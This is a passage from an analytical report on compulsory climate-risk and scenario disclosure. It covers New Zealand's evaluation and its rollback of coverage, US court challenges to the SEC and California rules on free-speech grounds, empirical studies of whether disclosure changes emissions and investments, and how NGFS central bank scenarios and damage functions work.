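The researchers also used market data, which don't depend on self-reports, to test whether companies with higher text scores had more liquid shares the following year, meaning shares that investors can trade without moving the price much. After the rule took effect, fuller reporting was associated with better liquidity, in line with research from other countries. Nearly all of the benefit went to companies whose reports already ranked in the top half before the rule. Gehricke and colleagues suggest that investors found these companies more credible, but advise caution because New Zealand's stock market is generally illiquid.

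The result does not show that anyone pressed a company to reduce its risks. Investors and lenders said in interviews that the statements had improved transparency but had not yet consistently changed their decisions, partly because few people read them. In 2025, reporting organisations complained more about a lack of demand for their disclosures than they had in 2023.

Companies' ratings for environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance also rose after the rule was announced. These ratings are a poor test because rating agencies give credit for disclosure, so a company can improve its rating by publishing information it already had. The researchers acknowledge that the agencies often look more at whether a disclosure exists than at its substance.

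Lower emissions would be more convincing evidence that companies had changed their conduct. Neither text score had a statistically significant link to a company's emissions intensity, its emissions relative to the size of its business, in the following year. The researchers attribute this to the time it takes to replace vehicles, boilers and other equipment, which is plausible so soon after the first compulsory reports. Emissions are also an incomplete test of scenario analysis. The jam maker could reduce its physical risk by signing a second fruit supplier without changing its emissions intensity. The evaluation has no comparable measure of whether companies became better protected against floods, droughts or a high carbon price.

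### What happened to investment funds

Funds can sell shares in days, so a change in behaviour should appear in their portfolios first. The evaluation's executive summary reports that ESG and carbon performance improved across all New Zealand funds after the rule began, and that the improvement was "more pronounced among mandated funds" on some measures. The main text goes further, concluding that fund managers with a duty to report significantly improved their portfolios relative to those without one.

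The method behind this is called difference-in-differences. It compares the change among funds with the duty to the change among funds without it:

*estimated effect = (after − before, reporting funds) − (after − before, other funds)*

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affect both groups, such as a worldwide shift in share prices. The table shows the results, adjusted for each fund's size, age and returns. A result significant at the 1 per cent level is very unlikely to be due to chance, while one significant only at the 10 per cent level is weak evidence.

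| Measure of a fund's holdings | Change among other funds once the rule took effect | Extra change among reporting funds after the announcement | Extra change among reporting funds once the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESG score (higher is better) | +1.31 (1% level) | +0.78 (10% level) | +0.73 (not significant) |
| Environmental score (higher is better) | +2.41 (1% level) | +1.12 (5% level) | +1.09 (10% level) |
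| ESG risk score (lower is better) | −1.82 (1% level) | +0.85 (not significant) | +0.78 (not significant) |
| Carbon intensity, direct emissions and purchased energy | −32.64 (1% level) | +0.15 (not significant) | +8.75 (not significant) |
| Carbon intensity, total | −310.58 (5% level) | −61.29 (not significant) | +98.15 (not significant) |

The last two columns show the estimated effects of the duty to report. Of these ten estimates, only one is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level that researchers usually require and two more at the 10 per cent level, and all three concern ratings. On carbon intensity, reporting funds did not improve significantly more than the others, and once the rule took effect their estimated improvement was slightly smaller. The gain of 1.09 points in the environmental score is small, since funds in the sample averaged 56 points and typically differed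 from that average by about 12.

The executive summary's wording about some measures is therefore defensible, but the main text's stronger conclusion is not well supported. The data mainly show that all funds improved, including those with no duty to report. Gehricke and colleagues read this as a change in practice across the industry. They may be right, and if the rule influenced every fund manager, comparing the two groups would miss part of its effect. But most of the funds' holdings are foreign, so the funds' averages could also have improved without managers selling any shares, if global companies were cutting their emissions or receiving better ratings for reasons unrelated to New Zealand.

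The team gathered data on 673 funds, but the comparisons use between 312 and 333, because many funds held too many companies without ratings or emissions data. An earlier analysis with a different data provider gave mixed results, with the carbon intensity of reporting funds rising relative to other funds after the announcement and falling after the rule took effect.

### The decision to cut coverage

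In October 2025, nine months before the evaluation appeared, the New Zealand government announced that it would narrow the regime. The threshold for listed companies would rise from NZ$60 million to NZ$1 billion, and fund managers would no longer report. According to *Major changes to climate-related disclosures announced*, a summary by the law firm Russell McVeagh, the ministry estimated that removing 66 listed companies and 22 fund managers would cut the number of reporting organisations from about 164 to 76. In June 2026 the government added nine health and life insurers to those being removed, which would leave around 67 organisations.

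The stated aims were to make the regime proportionate to New Zealand's size, reduce costs and support its capital markets. In the New Zealand Government's *Commonsense change to insurance reporting* (2026), commerce minister Cameron Brewer said companies had described climate reporting as a barrier to listing on the stock exchange. Organisations had also complained about cost in the ministry's consultation, which drew 93 submissions. Fund managers thought their statements were too complex for ordinary investors, and British firms had made the same complaint about reports on individual funds.

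The evaluation gives this argument some support. Most survey respondents put their internal and external costs at less than NZ$250,000 each, and few reported more than NZ$500,000 for either. A bill of NZ$250,000 is about 0.4 per cent of the market value of a company worth NZ$60 million, but would be trivial for one worth NZ$1 billion. The highest costs mostly fell on organisations new to climate reporting, and many organisations with substantial costs expected them to hold steady or fall.

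The government had less support for the exact threshold. MBIE's *Financial Markets Conduct Amendment Bill* (2025), an official background statement on the changes, records that the ministry had analysed thresholds of NZ$250 million and NZ$550 million before Cabinet chose NZ$1 billion. It adds that no published review or evaluation had informed the policy. Gehricke and colleagues point out that the new threshold is far above the options in the public consultation and almost double the equivalent for Australia's first group of reporting companies.

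The government also proposed to ease directors' liability. The original law automatically treated directors as having broken the reporting rules if their company did. The amendment removes this provision and protects companies and directors from liability for unsubstantiated statements in a climate report that complies with the standards. Some of those consulted had argued that the existing liability discouraged meaningful reporting. Their concern is reasonable, because nobody can prove a claim about 2050 as they can prove last year's sales, and fear of a lawsuit encourages boilerplate. However, the change also gives courts and regulators less power over a company that publishes an optimistic scenario with little evidence to support it.

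The Financial Services Council, a trade body, welcomed the package as "a positive step" for capital markets, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Proposed changes to coverage of climate reporting entities and liability provisions*. The McGuinness Institute, a think tank, began its submission to the parliamentary committee, *Financial Markets Conduct Amendment Bill (Amendment Paper No. 446)* (2025), by citing the regime's legal purpose, which includes encouraging organisations to consider climate risks routinely.

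Many companies could stop reporting before Parliament had voted, because the FMA said it would take no action against organisations that expected to leave the regime. The bill still had to pass its third reading in July 2026. The researchers plan another evaluation in 2028. The departures will leave them fewer reports to study, but will also let them compare companies that must continue scenario analysis with companies that are free to stop, which the first evaluation could not do.

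## The United States: climate reporting rules halted in court and by a change of government

California passed a climate risk reporting law in 2023 and a federal regulator adopted a national rule in 2024, but no company has yet had to publish a scenario analysis under either. The US cases therefore provide no evidence on whether such reports change what companies do, but they show how a reporting duty can fail before the first report is due. One obstacle, the constitutional protection of free speech, could also affect reports about AI.

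### The SEC's rule

Since 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had told companies that its general rules on disclosing risk also covered climate change. When it adopted a specific climate rule in March 2024, it described existing reports as "inconsistent, difficult-to-compare, and frequently boilerplate". Hejrani quotes this passage in *Climate Reporting Based on Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) Framework* and traces the problem to managers' incentives. Companies had to disclose only material risks, and it is so hard to judge whether a climate risk is material that many could treat disclosure as voluntary. Specific text might alarm investors or help competitors, while a long, vague passage is an easy way to guard against being sued for saying nothing.

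The SEC responded with a list of specific disclosures, many of them taken from the TCFD. It asked for less on scenario analysis than Britain or New Zealand did, and did not require any company to do the analysis. A company had to describe its scenarios, assumptions and expected financial effects only if it already used scenario analysis and the results pointed to a climate risk that was reasonably likely to have a material impact. Sidley's *SEC Finalizes Climate Related Disclosure Rules Ushering in a New Era* (2024) explains that information counts as material when reasonable investors would quite probably regard it as important. For future events, companies had to weigh both the probability and the size of the effect, according to Faegre Drinker's *SEC Issues Final Climate Disclosure Rules for Public Companies*.

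That test fits scenario analysis badly, because scenarios carry no probabilities. The jam maker's managers would have had to decide how likely the ruined harvests were before they knew whether to publish the €1 million loss, and could have left out a severe scenario by judging it improbable. The rule also gave companies a reason to avoid scenario analysis, because managers who had never done any would have had no scenario to describe, although they would still have had to report any material climate risk they knew about. The SEC reduced this disincentive with a safe harbour that limited private lawsuits over scenario analysis, much as New Zealand later proposed to ease directors' liability.

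No one knows how companies would have responded to the rule, because the SEC suspended it on 4 April 2024, less than a month after adopting it. Business groups and Republican state attorneys general had sued, arguing that the SEC had no authority to issue it. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025, Republicans took control of the commission. It stopped defending the rule in court on 27 March 2025, as Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026) records.

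The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the case, was then reviewing a rule that the SEC would neither defend nor repeal. In July 2025 the SEC asked the judges to decide the case anyway. A ruling against the rule would have spared the SEC a formal repeal. According to DLA Piper's *Eighth Circuit pauses SEC climate rules litigation pending SEC action* (2025), the judges declined in September, told the SEC that the fate of its rules was its own responsibility, and kept the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defence. The Climate Litigation Database shows that on 21 May 2026 they refused the challengers' request to restart the case.

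Eight days later the SEC proposed to repeal the rule, arguing that it exceeded the agency's legal authority and cost companies too much. The SEC (2026) added that disclosure duties should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". The evidence from Britain and New Zealand gives little reason to fear that effect, since most companies there kept their scenarios separate from their strategy. Public comments closed on 3 August 2026, and the SEC has not yet held a final vote. No court has decided whether the SEC had the authority to issue the rule. A change of government defeated it, and a future government that wanted a similar rule would face the same lawsuits.

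### California's law

California's Climate-Related Financial Risk Act (SB 261) covers public and private companies that do business in the state and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Every two years they must publish a report on their climate-related financial risks and what they are doing about them, following the TCFD recommendations, which include scenario analysis. A companion law, SB 253, requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) cites judicial estimates of about 2,675 companies under SB 261 and 1,971 under SB 253.

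The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged both laws in January 2024. According to Foley's *Ninth Circuit Stays Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261*, a judge dismissed their claims about federal supremacy and interstate commerce, which left the argument that the laws violated free speech. In August 2025 Judge Otis Wright in Los Angeles refused to block either law. The groups appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states.

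On 18 November 2025, six weeks before the first SB 261 reports were due, the Ninth Circuit blocked the law during the appeal. The court gave no reasons, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025) points out, so companies could not tell whether the judges thought the law unconstitutional or simply wanted to keep things as they were. The court gave its reasons almost a year later, on 9 November 2026, when all three judges on the panel found that SB 261 probably violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

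### How the free speech argument works

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. A law compels speech whenever it requires a company to state something it might prefer not to, such as the ingredients in a jar of jam. Most such laws are legal, so the dispute is usually about how strictly a court should examine them.

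| Test | When judges apply it | What the government must show | What the jam maker might have to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising | Purely factual and uncontroversial statements about a company's own goods or services | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and is not unduly burdensome | The sugar content of the jam |
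| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech, broadly meaning speech tied to a sale or an investment | The duty directly serves a substantial interest and does not go much further than necessary | Last year's emissions from the kettles |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The interest is compelling and no less restrictive measure would serve it | How climate change should alter the company's strategy |

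Governments rarely pass the strict test, so it matters a great deal whether a climate risk report counts as commercial speech. Judge Wright thought it did. But Latham & Watkins report that he ruled out the *Zauderer* test because a risk assessment is speculative by definition and cannot be purely factual. He applied a more demanding test instead and still let the law stand.

The Ninth Circuit treated the two laws differently. It applied intermediate scrutiny to SB 253's requirement that companies report figures for their own emissions and purchased energy, and allowed that requirement to go ahead. These figures are facts about a company's operations, and investors can use them. The judges compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", in a passage quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

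SB 261, by contrast, would make companies answer what the court called "a speculative and contested policy question". According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges objected that companies would have to predict uncertain developments, such as new laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and take a position on how climate change ought to influence their business.

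An inspector could check how much gas the jam maker used last year against its bills. Nobody can check today whether governments will have raised the carbon price by 2035, and the managers' answer may reveal what they think of climate policy. Whether they should give up the river valley is a matter of judgment rather than fact. The more a report consists of such answers, the more it resembles an opinion on a public controversy, which is why the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny.

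Under that test, California had to show that no milder measure would work. The judges thought the state could encourage voluntary disclosure, circulate what companies had already published, or regulate emissions directly. They also found no proof that SB 261 would reduce emissions. The state did have such evidence for requiring companies to report their emissions figures, from studies which found that emissions fell by about 7 to 8 per cent under compulsory reporting. The New Zealand evaluation would not have helped California, because it found no link between fuller reports and lower emissions. However, emissions are a poor measure of a law about companies' own exposure to climate risk.

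Pillsbury reports that at the January 2026 hearing, California replied that climate risk is a commercial measure like any other and that the law imposes no government view. This argument is serious because a company could report that it expects no harm from climate change, and ordinary accounts already contain many predictions, such as how many customers will fail to pay. It is not obvious why an estimate of flood damage should be more political than an estimate of bad debts. The judges answered that SB 261 makes companies express value-laden judgments on a contested subject within a framework set by the state, even if the companies choose the conclusions themselves.

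The ruling is preliminary and decides only that California cannot enforce SB 261 while the lawsuit continues. The case now goes back to Judge Wright. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that one of the three judges, Mark Bennett, would have blocked both laws entirely, and that the Chamber of Commerce intends to seek permanent injunctions.

### Designing a duty that could survive

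Two earlier Ninth Circuit rulings on internet companies help show which features of a scenario duty matter. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the judges considered a California law that required social media platforms to report how their terms of service defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content (the opinion is excerpted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*). The platforms could describe their policies in their own words, but the state had chosen the controversial categories, and the judges found that the duty probably violated the First Amendment.

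Letting companies report in their own words therefore doesn't guarantee that a rule will survive in court, but it avoids the more obvious problem of making them recite the government's opinion. Prescribed wording is less legally risky when it states plain, undisputed facts, as a sugar label does. A form that asks for dates, quantities and test results would probably be easier to defend than an open question about strategy, and would leave less room for boilerplate.

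Keeping reports confidential does not necessarily protect a reporting law from a First Amendment challenge. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) considered a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material, and to give the assessment to the state's attorney general on request. The state pointed out that these documents would stay confidential, but the court replied that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads what a company has to write. Confidentiality may still make a reporting duty look less burdensome, but it would have defeated the purpose of SB 261, which was partly to inform investors.

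In the same opinion, the court suggested that a duty to measure certain risks from a service and report them to the government might be acceptable, and that the problem was asking businesses to judge how harmful speech is. A report on whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon is closer to a product safety assessment, though a developer could object that the model's answers are also speech.

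The distinction between fact and opinion probably matters most. For an AI developer, the results of completed tests, past security incidents and current safeguards resemble the kettle emissions. A forecast of how society will cope with more capable models is closer to the reports required by SB 261. The conditional calculation used in a stress test falls between the two: if two harvests fail in a row, the jam maker loses €2 million. Managers do not have to say whether the harvests will fail, so the calculation should be easier to defend than a prediction. But it still rests on estimates, and the Ninth Circuit blocked the part of SB 253 on emissions from suppliers and customers partly because companies would have to rely on industry averages and data held by others. A scenario in which a criminal misuses a model likewise depends on the conduct of people outside the company.

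Judges also disagree about which disclosures count as factual. When the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law on drug price reporting, Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part. According to the summary in PhRMA's *Petition Appendix* (2026), he considered the disclosure of pricing strategy to be noncommercial speech and concluded that requiring it could not survive strict scrutiny.

A duty to report catastrophic risks would have an advantage over SB 261, because preventing mass casualties is a stronger public interest than informing investors and a developer would be reporting on a danger from its own product. But a strong interest is not enough to pass the strict test. A developer could argue that the state should test models itself or regulate dangerous conduct directly, just as the judges told California to regulate emissions. Developers could make this argument against California's SB 53 and New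 York's RAISE Act, two laws on reporting by frontier developers, although the Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind the federal courts in New York.

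## Studies across many companies: does climate disclosure change what companies do?

The British and New Zealand reviews each covered one country, and much of their evidence about what companies did came from the companies themselves. Other researchers have compared hundreds or thousands of companies using report texts, share prices, investment holdings and emissions records. Their studies address whether companies publish more, whether what they publish is specific, and whether they then behave differently.

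### How much companies publish

Most large listed companies now publish something about sustainability. In 2024, 12,900 of 44,152 listed companies did so, and they made up 91 per cent of the world's stock market value, according to OECD figures in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Corporate Sustainability* (2025).

Scenario analysis is much rarer. The IFRS Foundation's *Progress on Corporate Climate-related Disclosures* (2024) used software to search the English-language reports of 3,814 listed companies for each of the eleven TCFD disclosures. In 2023, 63 per cent of the companies disclosed their greenhouse gas emissions, but only 11 per cent described how resilient their strategy was under different scenarios. That was the lowest share for any of the eleven disclosures, though it was up from 9 per cent in 2022. It reached 22 per cent in Europe and 18 per cent among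 energy companies. The software checked only whether a disclosure was present, not how good it was.

Companies seem to provide more information when someone asks them directly. The non-profit CDP collects environmental data from companies through a questionnaire. Its *Scaling the standard* found that half of the companies assessed had answered at least half of the scenario questions that match IFRS S2. However, companies that fill in a voluntary questionnaire are probably more willing to disclose than average, and answering half the questions is a different test from the one the IFRS Foundation used.

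In Britain and New Zealand, reporting jumped when the rules took effect. Voluntary support for the TCFD had increased reporting much less. In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, Bingler et al. (2022) trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to find climate information in company reports and sort it under the four TCFD headings. They applied it to six years of annual reports from more than 800 companies that had publicly endorsed the TCFD, including reports that predated the recommendations.

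In a summary of the results, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold report that disclosure rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between 2017 and 2020. Most of the increase came under governance and risk management, where a company can describe its committees and procedures without revealing how much it could lose. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote particularly little about strategy and about metrics and targets. French companies disclosed more overall and much more under those two headings. France was also the only country where detailed climate reporting was already compulsory for large financial institutions. This is consistent with compulsion reducing cherry-picking, but French companies may also have differed in other ways.

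### Whether the text is specific

A longer report is not necessarily more informative. Several studies covered in *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of text-analysis research, found that companies with higher emissions tend to write more about climate change.

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, therefore measured vagueness directly. ClimateBERT picked out companies' climate commitments and separated those with specific, quantifiable content from the rest. The researchers then calculated a score for each report:

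*cheap talk index = non-specific climate commitments ÷ all climate commitments*

Suppose the jam maker publishes five commitments. One promises electric kettles by 2030, and the other four are statements like "we are committed to a sustainable future". Its index is four out of five, or 0.8.

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues scored 14,584 annual reports from about 1,500 large companies in developed countries. They found that between 2010 and 2020, climate commitments increased by nearly 20 per cent and cheap talk by almost 80 per cent, so a growing share of the commitments were vague.

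Companies that supported the TCFD scored about 0.03 to 0.04 higher on the index than comparable companies that did not. For 2017 to 2020 alone, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, an investor group that presses selected companies on climate change, scored about 0.04 to 0.06 lower. Companies chose whether to support the TCFD and investors chose whom to press, so these figures do not prove cause and effect. But they suggest that endorsing the recommendations did little to make companies more specific, and that questions from large shareholders may have done more.

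The evidence that companies with vague disclosures also behave worse is mixed. Bingler and colleagues found that total emissions grew faster from 2017 to 2020 at companies with a higher index, but they found no such link over the whole period from 2010. The index covers only commitments, so a company could score well by publishing precise emissions targets alongside a useless drought scenario.

The evidence is less clear on whether a legal duty makes companies more specific. After their first study, Bingler and colleagues suggested that compulsory reporting might solve the problem. After their second, they concluded that even compulsory TCFD reporting would be too imprecise for investors without further standards and guidance. Auditing may help, since *Climate disclosure in financial statements* finds that companies' climate disclosures in audited accounts match their actual exposure more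 closely than their disclosures elsewhere, and seem to crowd out empty talk. But audited accounts are also subject to legal enforcement, while most of the other text was voluntary, so the closer match cannot be credited to auditors alone.

### Rules that changed investments and emissions

The strongest studies of company conduct use difference-in-differences, the same method as the New Zealand fund comparison. Its estimates are reliable only if the companies under a rule and those outside it would have changed in parallel without the rule.

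**France.** The largest estimated effect comes from a study of Article 173 of a French energy law. From January 2016, the law required insurers, pension funds and asset managers, but not banks, to report their exposure to climate risk and their efforts to limit climate change, or explain why they had not. Investors could choose their own methods. *Showing off cleaner hands* (Mésonnier and Nguyen, 2021) tracked holdings of 15,523 shares and bonds issued by fossil fuel companies, and compared the French investors covered by the law with French banks and with financial institutions in other euro area countries. The covered investors' holdings fell by about 39 per cent relative to the comparison group, equivalent to about €28 billion.

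The fall was relative to other institutions. Fossil fuel holdings of euro area financial institutions as a whole rose in market value from €377 billion in 2013 to €488 billion in 2019, so part of the gap could come from other institutions buying more. The effect was about twice as large for coal and unconventional fuels as for conventional oil and gas, and 3.5 times as large for companies outside the euro area as for those inside it. Mésonnier and Nguyen point out that campaigners had been scrutinising these investments, which gave institutions a reason to sell the most conspicuous ones first. Selling a share reduces the investor's exposure but transfers the share to another owner, so the coal mine may carry on as before.

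**The United Kingdom.** Since 2013, UK-incorporated listed companies have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared European plants owned by these companies with plants owned by listed companies in other EU countries. Emissions from the UK companies' plants fell by about 8 per cent relative to the others, and the UK companies' gross margins did not change significantly.

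This effect is striking because a public register already listed the emissions of every plant in the study. The rule mainly combined these figures into one total per company, which made it easier for outsiders to blame a heavy emitter. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, a second study of the same rule, also found a fall in emissions and attributes it to pressure from investors, other stakeholders and competitors. Share returns were unusually good for companies that disclosed low emissions for their industry and unusually poor for those that disclosed high emissions. Pressure from investors seems to have worked here, at least for a number that they could compare across companies.

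Results from the United States are less encouraging. A federal programme that began in 2010 required sites emitting at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year to report their emissions, which the government then published. In *Under Pressure?*, Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues (2022) compared US companies that owned such sites with companies that did not, from 2007 to 2016. They objected that earlier studies, including the one by Downar and colleagues, had looked only at regulated sites and so would miss emissions that a company moved elsewhere. They also counted only 24 UK companies in the Downar study. Their own study used each company's worldwide direct emissions.

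The paper estimates that the programme improved the reporting companies' carbon intensity, or emissions per dollar of assets, by about 18.5 per cent. It reports that total emissions fell by 14.6 per cent among these companies and by 43.3 per cent among the others. The 14.6 per cent figure adds two percentage changes that should have been compounded. The paper's own regression implies a fall of about 27 per cent, which is still smaller than the fall among the other companies.

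The improvement in emissions intensity is also doubtful. Reporting companies, mostly in high-emission industries, began at about 0.43 tonnes per $1,000 of assets and cut this by 0.096. The other companies began below 0.09 and cut this by 0.017. The reporting companies' cut was far larger in absolute terms, but both groups improved by roughly a fifth, so their different starting points may explain much of the apparent effect.

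NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) summarises a study by Yang, Muller and Liang, which found that emission rates fell by 7 per cent at power plants covered by the US programme. However, companies that owned both large and small plants appeared to shift production to the small ones below the reporting threshold, where emission rates rose by 25 to 56 per cent. A company could therefore improve its published figures partly by moving emissions to its smaller plants.

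Emissions from industrial sites more generally fell by 7.9 per cent once the figures became public, apparently because companies could compare themselves with their rivals. Measuring emissions without publishing them seems to have had no effect. Bauckloh and colleagues cite an earlier study by Matisoff that found no effect from reporting programmes run by US states, but a cross-country study by Tan, Luo and Su, *Mandatory GHG disclosure and corporate emissions*, found that compulsory reporting reduced the emissions of companies and of their suppliers and customers. This suggests that companies were not simply passing emissions along the supply chain.

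In January 2016 California's insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, ordered insurers with more than $100 million in annual premiums to disclose their fossil fuel investments (Insurance Journal, *California’s Climate Risk Database Calls Out Insurer Carbon Investments*, 2017). Insurers covered by the rule cut these investments by about 20 per cent relative to other insurers, and kept them lower after the state withdrew the requirement. They also became more likely to adopt formal policies on climate risk.

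At the same time, Jones had asked insurers to sell their thermal coal investments, so some may have been responding to that request rather than to the disclosure. The early sales were small. A year later, the California Department of Insurance counted just over $4 billion in divestment from coal and other fossil fuels, while insurers still held $521 billion in fossil fuel-related securities.

### Why a scenario is harder to act on than a number

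Despite their flaws, these studies give good reason to think that publishing a measured quantity can change behaviour. Emissions usually fall by less than 10 per cent. Investors, who can sell a bond in minutes, have changed their holdings by more. But almost all the studies tested the disclosure of emissions or investments, and a scenario is a different kind of information.

| | Last year's emissions from the kettles | A ruined harvest in 2035 |
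|---|---|---|
| How a reader can check it | Against the gas bills | By questioning the assumptions, since the outcome is years away |
| How a reader can compare it with a rival's | Directly, in tonnes | Only if both companies made similar assumptions |
| How the company can make it look better | Burn less gas, or move production to a site outside the rule | Sign a second fruit supplier, or assume a milder drought |

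The pressure that worked on British emitters depended on what the first two rows of the table describe. Investors could see which companies emitted more than their peers, and a lower figure the next year normally meant that a company had burned less fuel. When companies choose their own scenarios, a better result may mean only that managers changed an assumption.

One study examined a duty closer to scenario reporting, a survey in which insurers describe how they assess and manage climate risk. US states have gradually adopted the survey, starting at different times. According to Legal Planet's *Worrying gaps in CA climate disclosure implementation* (2026), Cheng and colleagues used these differences to measure the survey's effect and found that insurers required to answer cut their fossil fuel investments by an average of 13.1 per cent. This suggests that a duty to describe risks in words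 can influence decisions. It does not show whether the insurers analysed their risks well or were better prepared for floods and fires.

### How investors respond to scenario analysis

A 2025 study by Ding, Jona, Potter and Soderstrom looked at scenario analysis itself, using US companies that voluntarily answered CDP's questionnaire between 2018 and 2022. *Beyond Disclosure*, Potter's summary for the University of Melbourne, reports that the stock market valued companies more highly if they conducted scenario analysis, especially if they used it to inform their strategy. Investors also tended to favour quantitative analysis, but only from companies able to do it properly.

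Potter concludes that scenario analysis matters when it changes decisions. That is plausible, but the study measured what investors thought of companies, not whether the companies had become safer. The companies had also volunteered, and well-managed companies may both use scenarios in their strategy and, for other reasons, earn higher valuations. A company forced to produce an analysis might not gain the same benefit.

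Investors also seem to make little use of the figures. Demers, Hendrikse and Metzner (2024), in *TCFD Reporting*, studied CDP data for 5,454 companies in 26 advanced economies over the same years. Companies' own estimates of the financial impact of climate change had no significant link to their market value. Investors may have found the estimates too uncertain or too distant, or may not have noticed them. The two studies are compatible if investors treat scenario analysis as a sign of competent management but disregard its results. The jam maker might then gain from saying that it had analysed a ruined harvest, even if few investors used the €1 million loss to value the company.

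Demers and colleagues also found that companies listing more transition risks had lower market values, but found no such link for physical risks. The simplest explanation is that companies facing more transition risks are worth less. Even so, a finance chief who noticed the pattern would have a reason to keep the list short, like the British finance chiefs who resisted publishing damaging scenarios.

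These studies support requiring companies to publish measured, comparable figures when the aim is to lower those figures. They do not establish whether compulsory scenario analysis reduces the risks it describes. A direct test would check whether companies required to do scenario analysis prepared more than similar companies that were not, for example by adding suppliers or raising flood defences. Comparing severe losses instead would take far longer, because they are rare even among badly prepared companies.

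## Central bank climate scenarios: how they are built and why critics called them too mild

Under IFRS S2, companies choose their own scenarios, but few can model the world economy, so many borrow existing ones. In finance, the main source is the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors. World Commerce Review's *Understanding the economic losses from climate change*, a column by European Central Bank staff, describes the NGFS scenarios as a cornerstone of climate risk assessment in the sector. A free, shared set saves money and makes results easier to compare. But if the scenarios are too mild, everyone who relies on them will underestimate the danger in the same way.

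According to the NGFS's *From Principles to Practice* (2026), the network grew from eight founding members in December 2017 to 152 members in January 2026. It published its first scenarios in 2020 and its fifth release in November 2024. Research institutes in Europe and the United States do the modelling, which is described in the fifth release's technical documentation (NGFS 2024).

The fifth release contains seven scenarios.

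| Scenario | What governments do | Warming at the end of the century |
|---|---|---|
| Low Demand | Act immediately, while energy demand falls | 1.1°C, after a peak of 1.6°C |
| Net Zero 2050 | Act immediately, with fast technological change | 1.4°C, after a peak of 1.7°C |
| Delayed Transition | Act late, then cut emissions quickly | 1.7°C, after a peak of 1.8°C |
| Below 2°C | Act immediately, with slower technological change | 1.8°C |
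| Nationally Determined Contributions | Carry out everything they have pledged | 2.3°C |
| Fragmented World | Act late and unevenly | 2.4°C |
| Current Policies | Add nothing to existing policies | 3.0°C |

The hottest of the seven scenarios only just meets New Zealand's requirement for a scenario with warming of 3°C or more. All seven also use the same middle-of-the-road assumptions about population and economic growth.

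### From emissions to a bank's loan book

Each scenario passes through a chain of models, and the results of one become the inputs of the next.

**Emissions.** Three large models of energy, land use and the economy (REMIND-MAgPIE, MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM and GCAM) each work out roughly the cheapest way to meet the world's demand for energy. To represent a climate policy, the modellers raise the carbon price until emissions fall to the level the scenario allows. For example, reaching net zero in 2050 takes a carbon price of about $300 a tonne by 2035, according to the NGFS (2024) overview of the fifth release. A price like this would raise the jam maker's gas bill. In the standard runs, the businesses and households in these models ignore future climate damage when they save and invest.

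A simplified climate model called MAGICC turns the emissions into a range of possible temperature paths. Under the Current Policies scenario, the central path reaches 3.0°C of warming.

A formula called a damage function converts a rise in temperature into a percentage loss of economic output for each country and year. It covers chronic physical risk, meaning the effects of gradual changes in the climate.

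An economic model called NiGEM uses the energy prices, carbon taxes and output losses to calculate inflation, unemployment, interest rates, house prices and other figures for more than 50 countries. Banks already use these kinds of figures in their ordinary risk models.

**The bank's own figures.** The NGFS supplies the gas price and the state of the economy, but the bank has to do the last step itself and judge how they would affect the jam maker. Suppose it has lent the company €4 million and would recover half if the company failed. It normally puts the chance of failure at 1 per cent a year, so its expected annual loss is €20,000. If it judges that the scenario's higher gas price and weaker economy would raise that chance to 2 per cent, the expected loss doubles to €40,000.

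Separate models estimate the damage from droughts, heatwaves, floods and cyclones, and their results also feed into NiGEM. These estimates can be rough. The drought model, for example, divides the world into squares about 50 kilometres across, counts the months of exceptional drought in each, and assumes that every such month destroys a twelfth of the year's harvest. It would therefore record a three-month drought in the jam maker's valley as the loss of a quarter of the crop, whatever the season. The real loss might be nearly the whole crop if the drought came during the three months when the fruit ripens, but very little if it came in winter. The NGFS lists accounting for seasons among the improvements it could make.

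### Why the damage function matters so much

Two people can agree on the emissions and the temperature and still disagree widely about the economic loss. A well-known damage function comes from DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus:

*share of output lost = 0.00236 × T²*

T is the warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times. At 3°C the loss is 0.00236 × 9, or about 2 per cent of output. Because the formula squares the temperature, doubling the warming quadruples the loss, but even at 6°C the loss is only about 8.5 per cent.

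Another economist, Martin Weitzman, thought this far too optimistic for extreme warming and proposed a steeper function:

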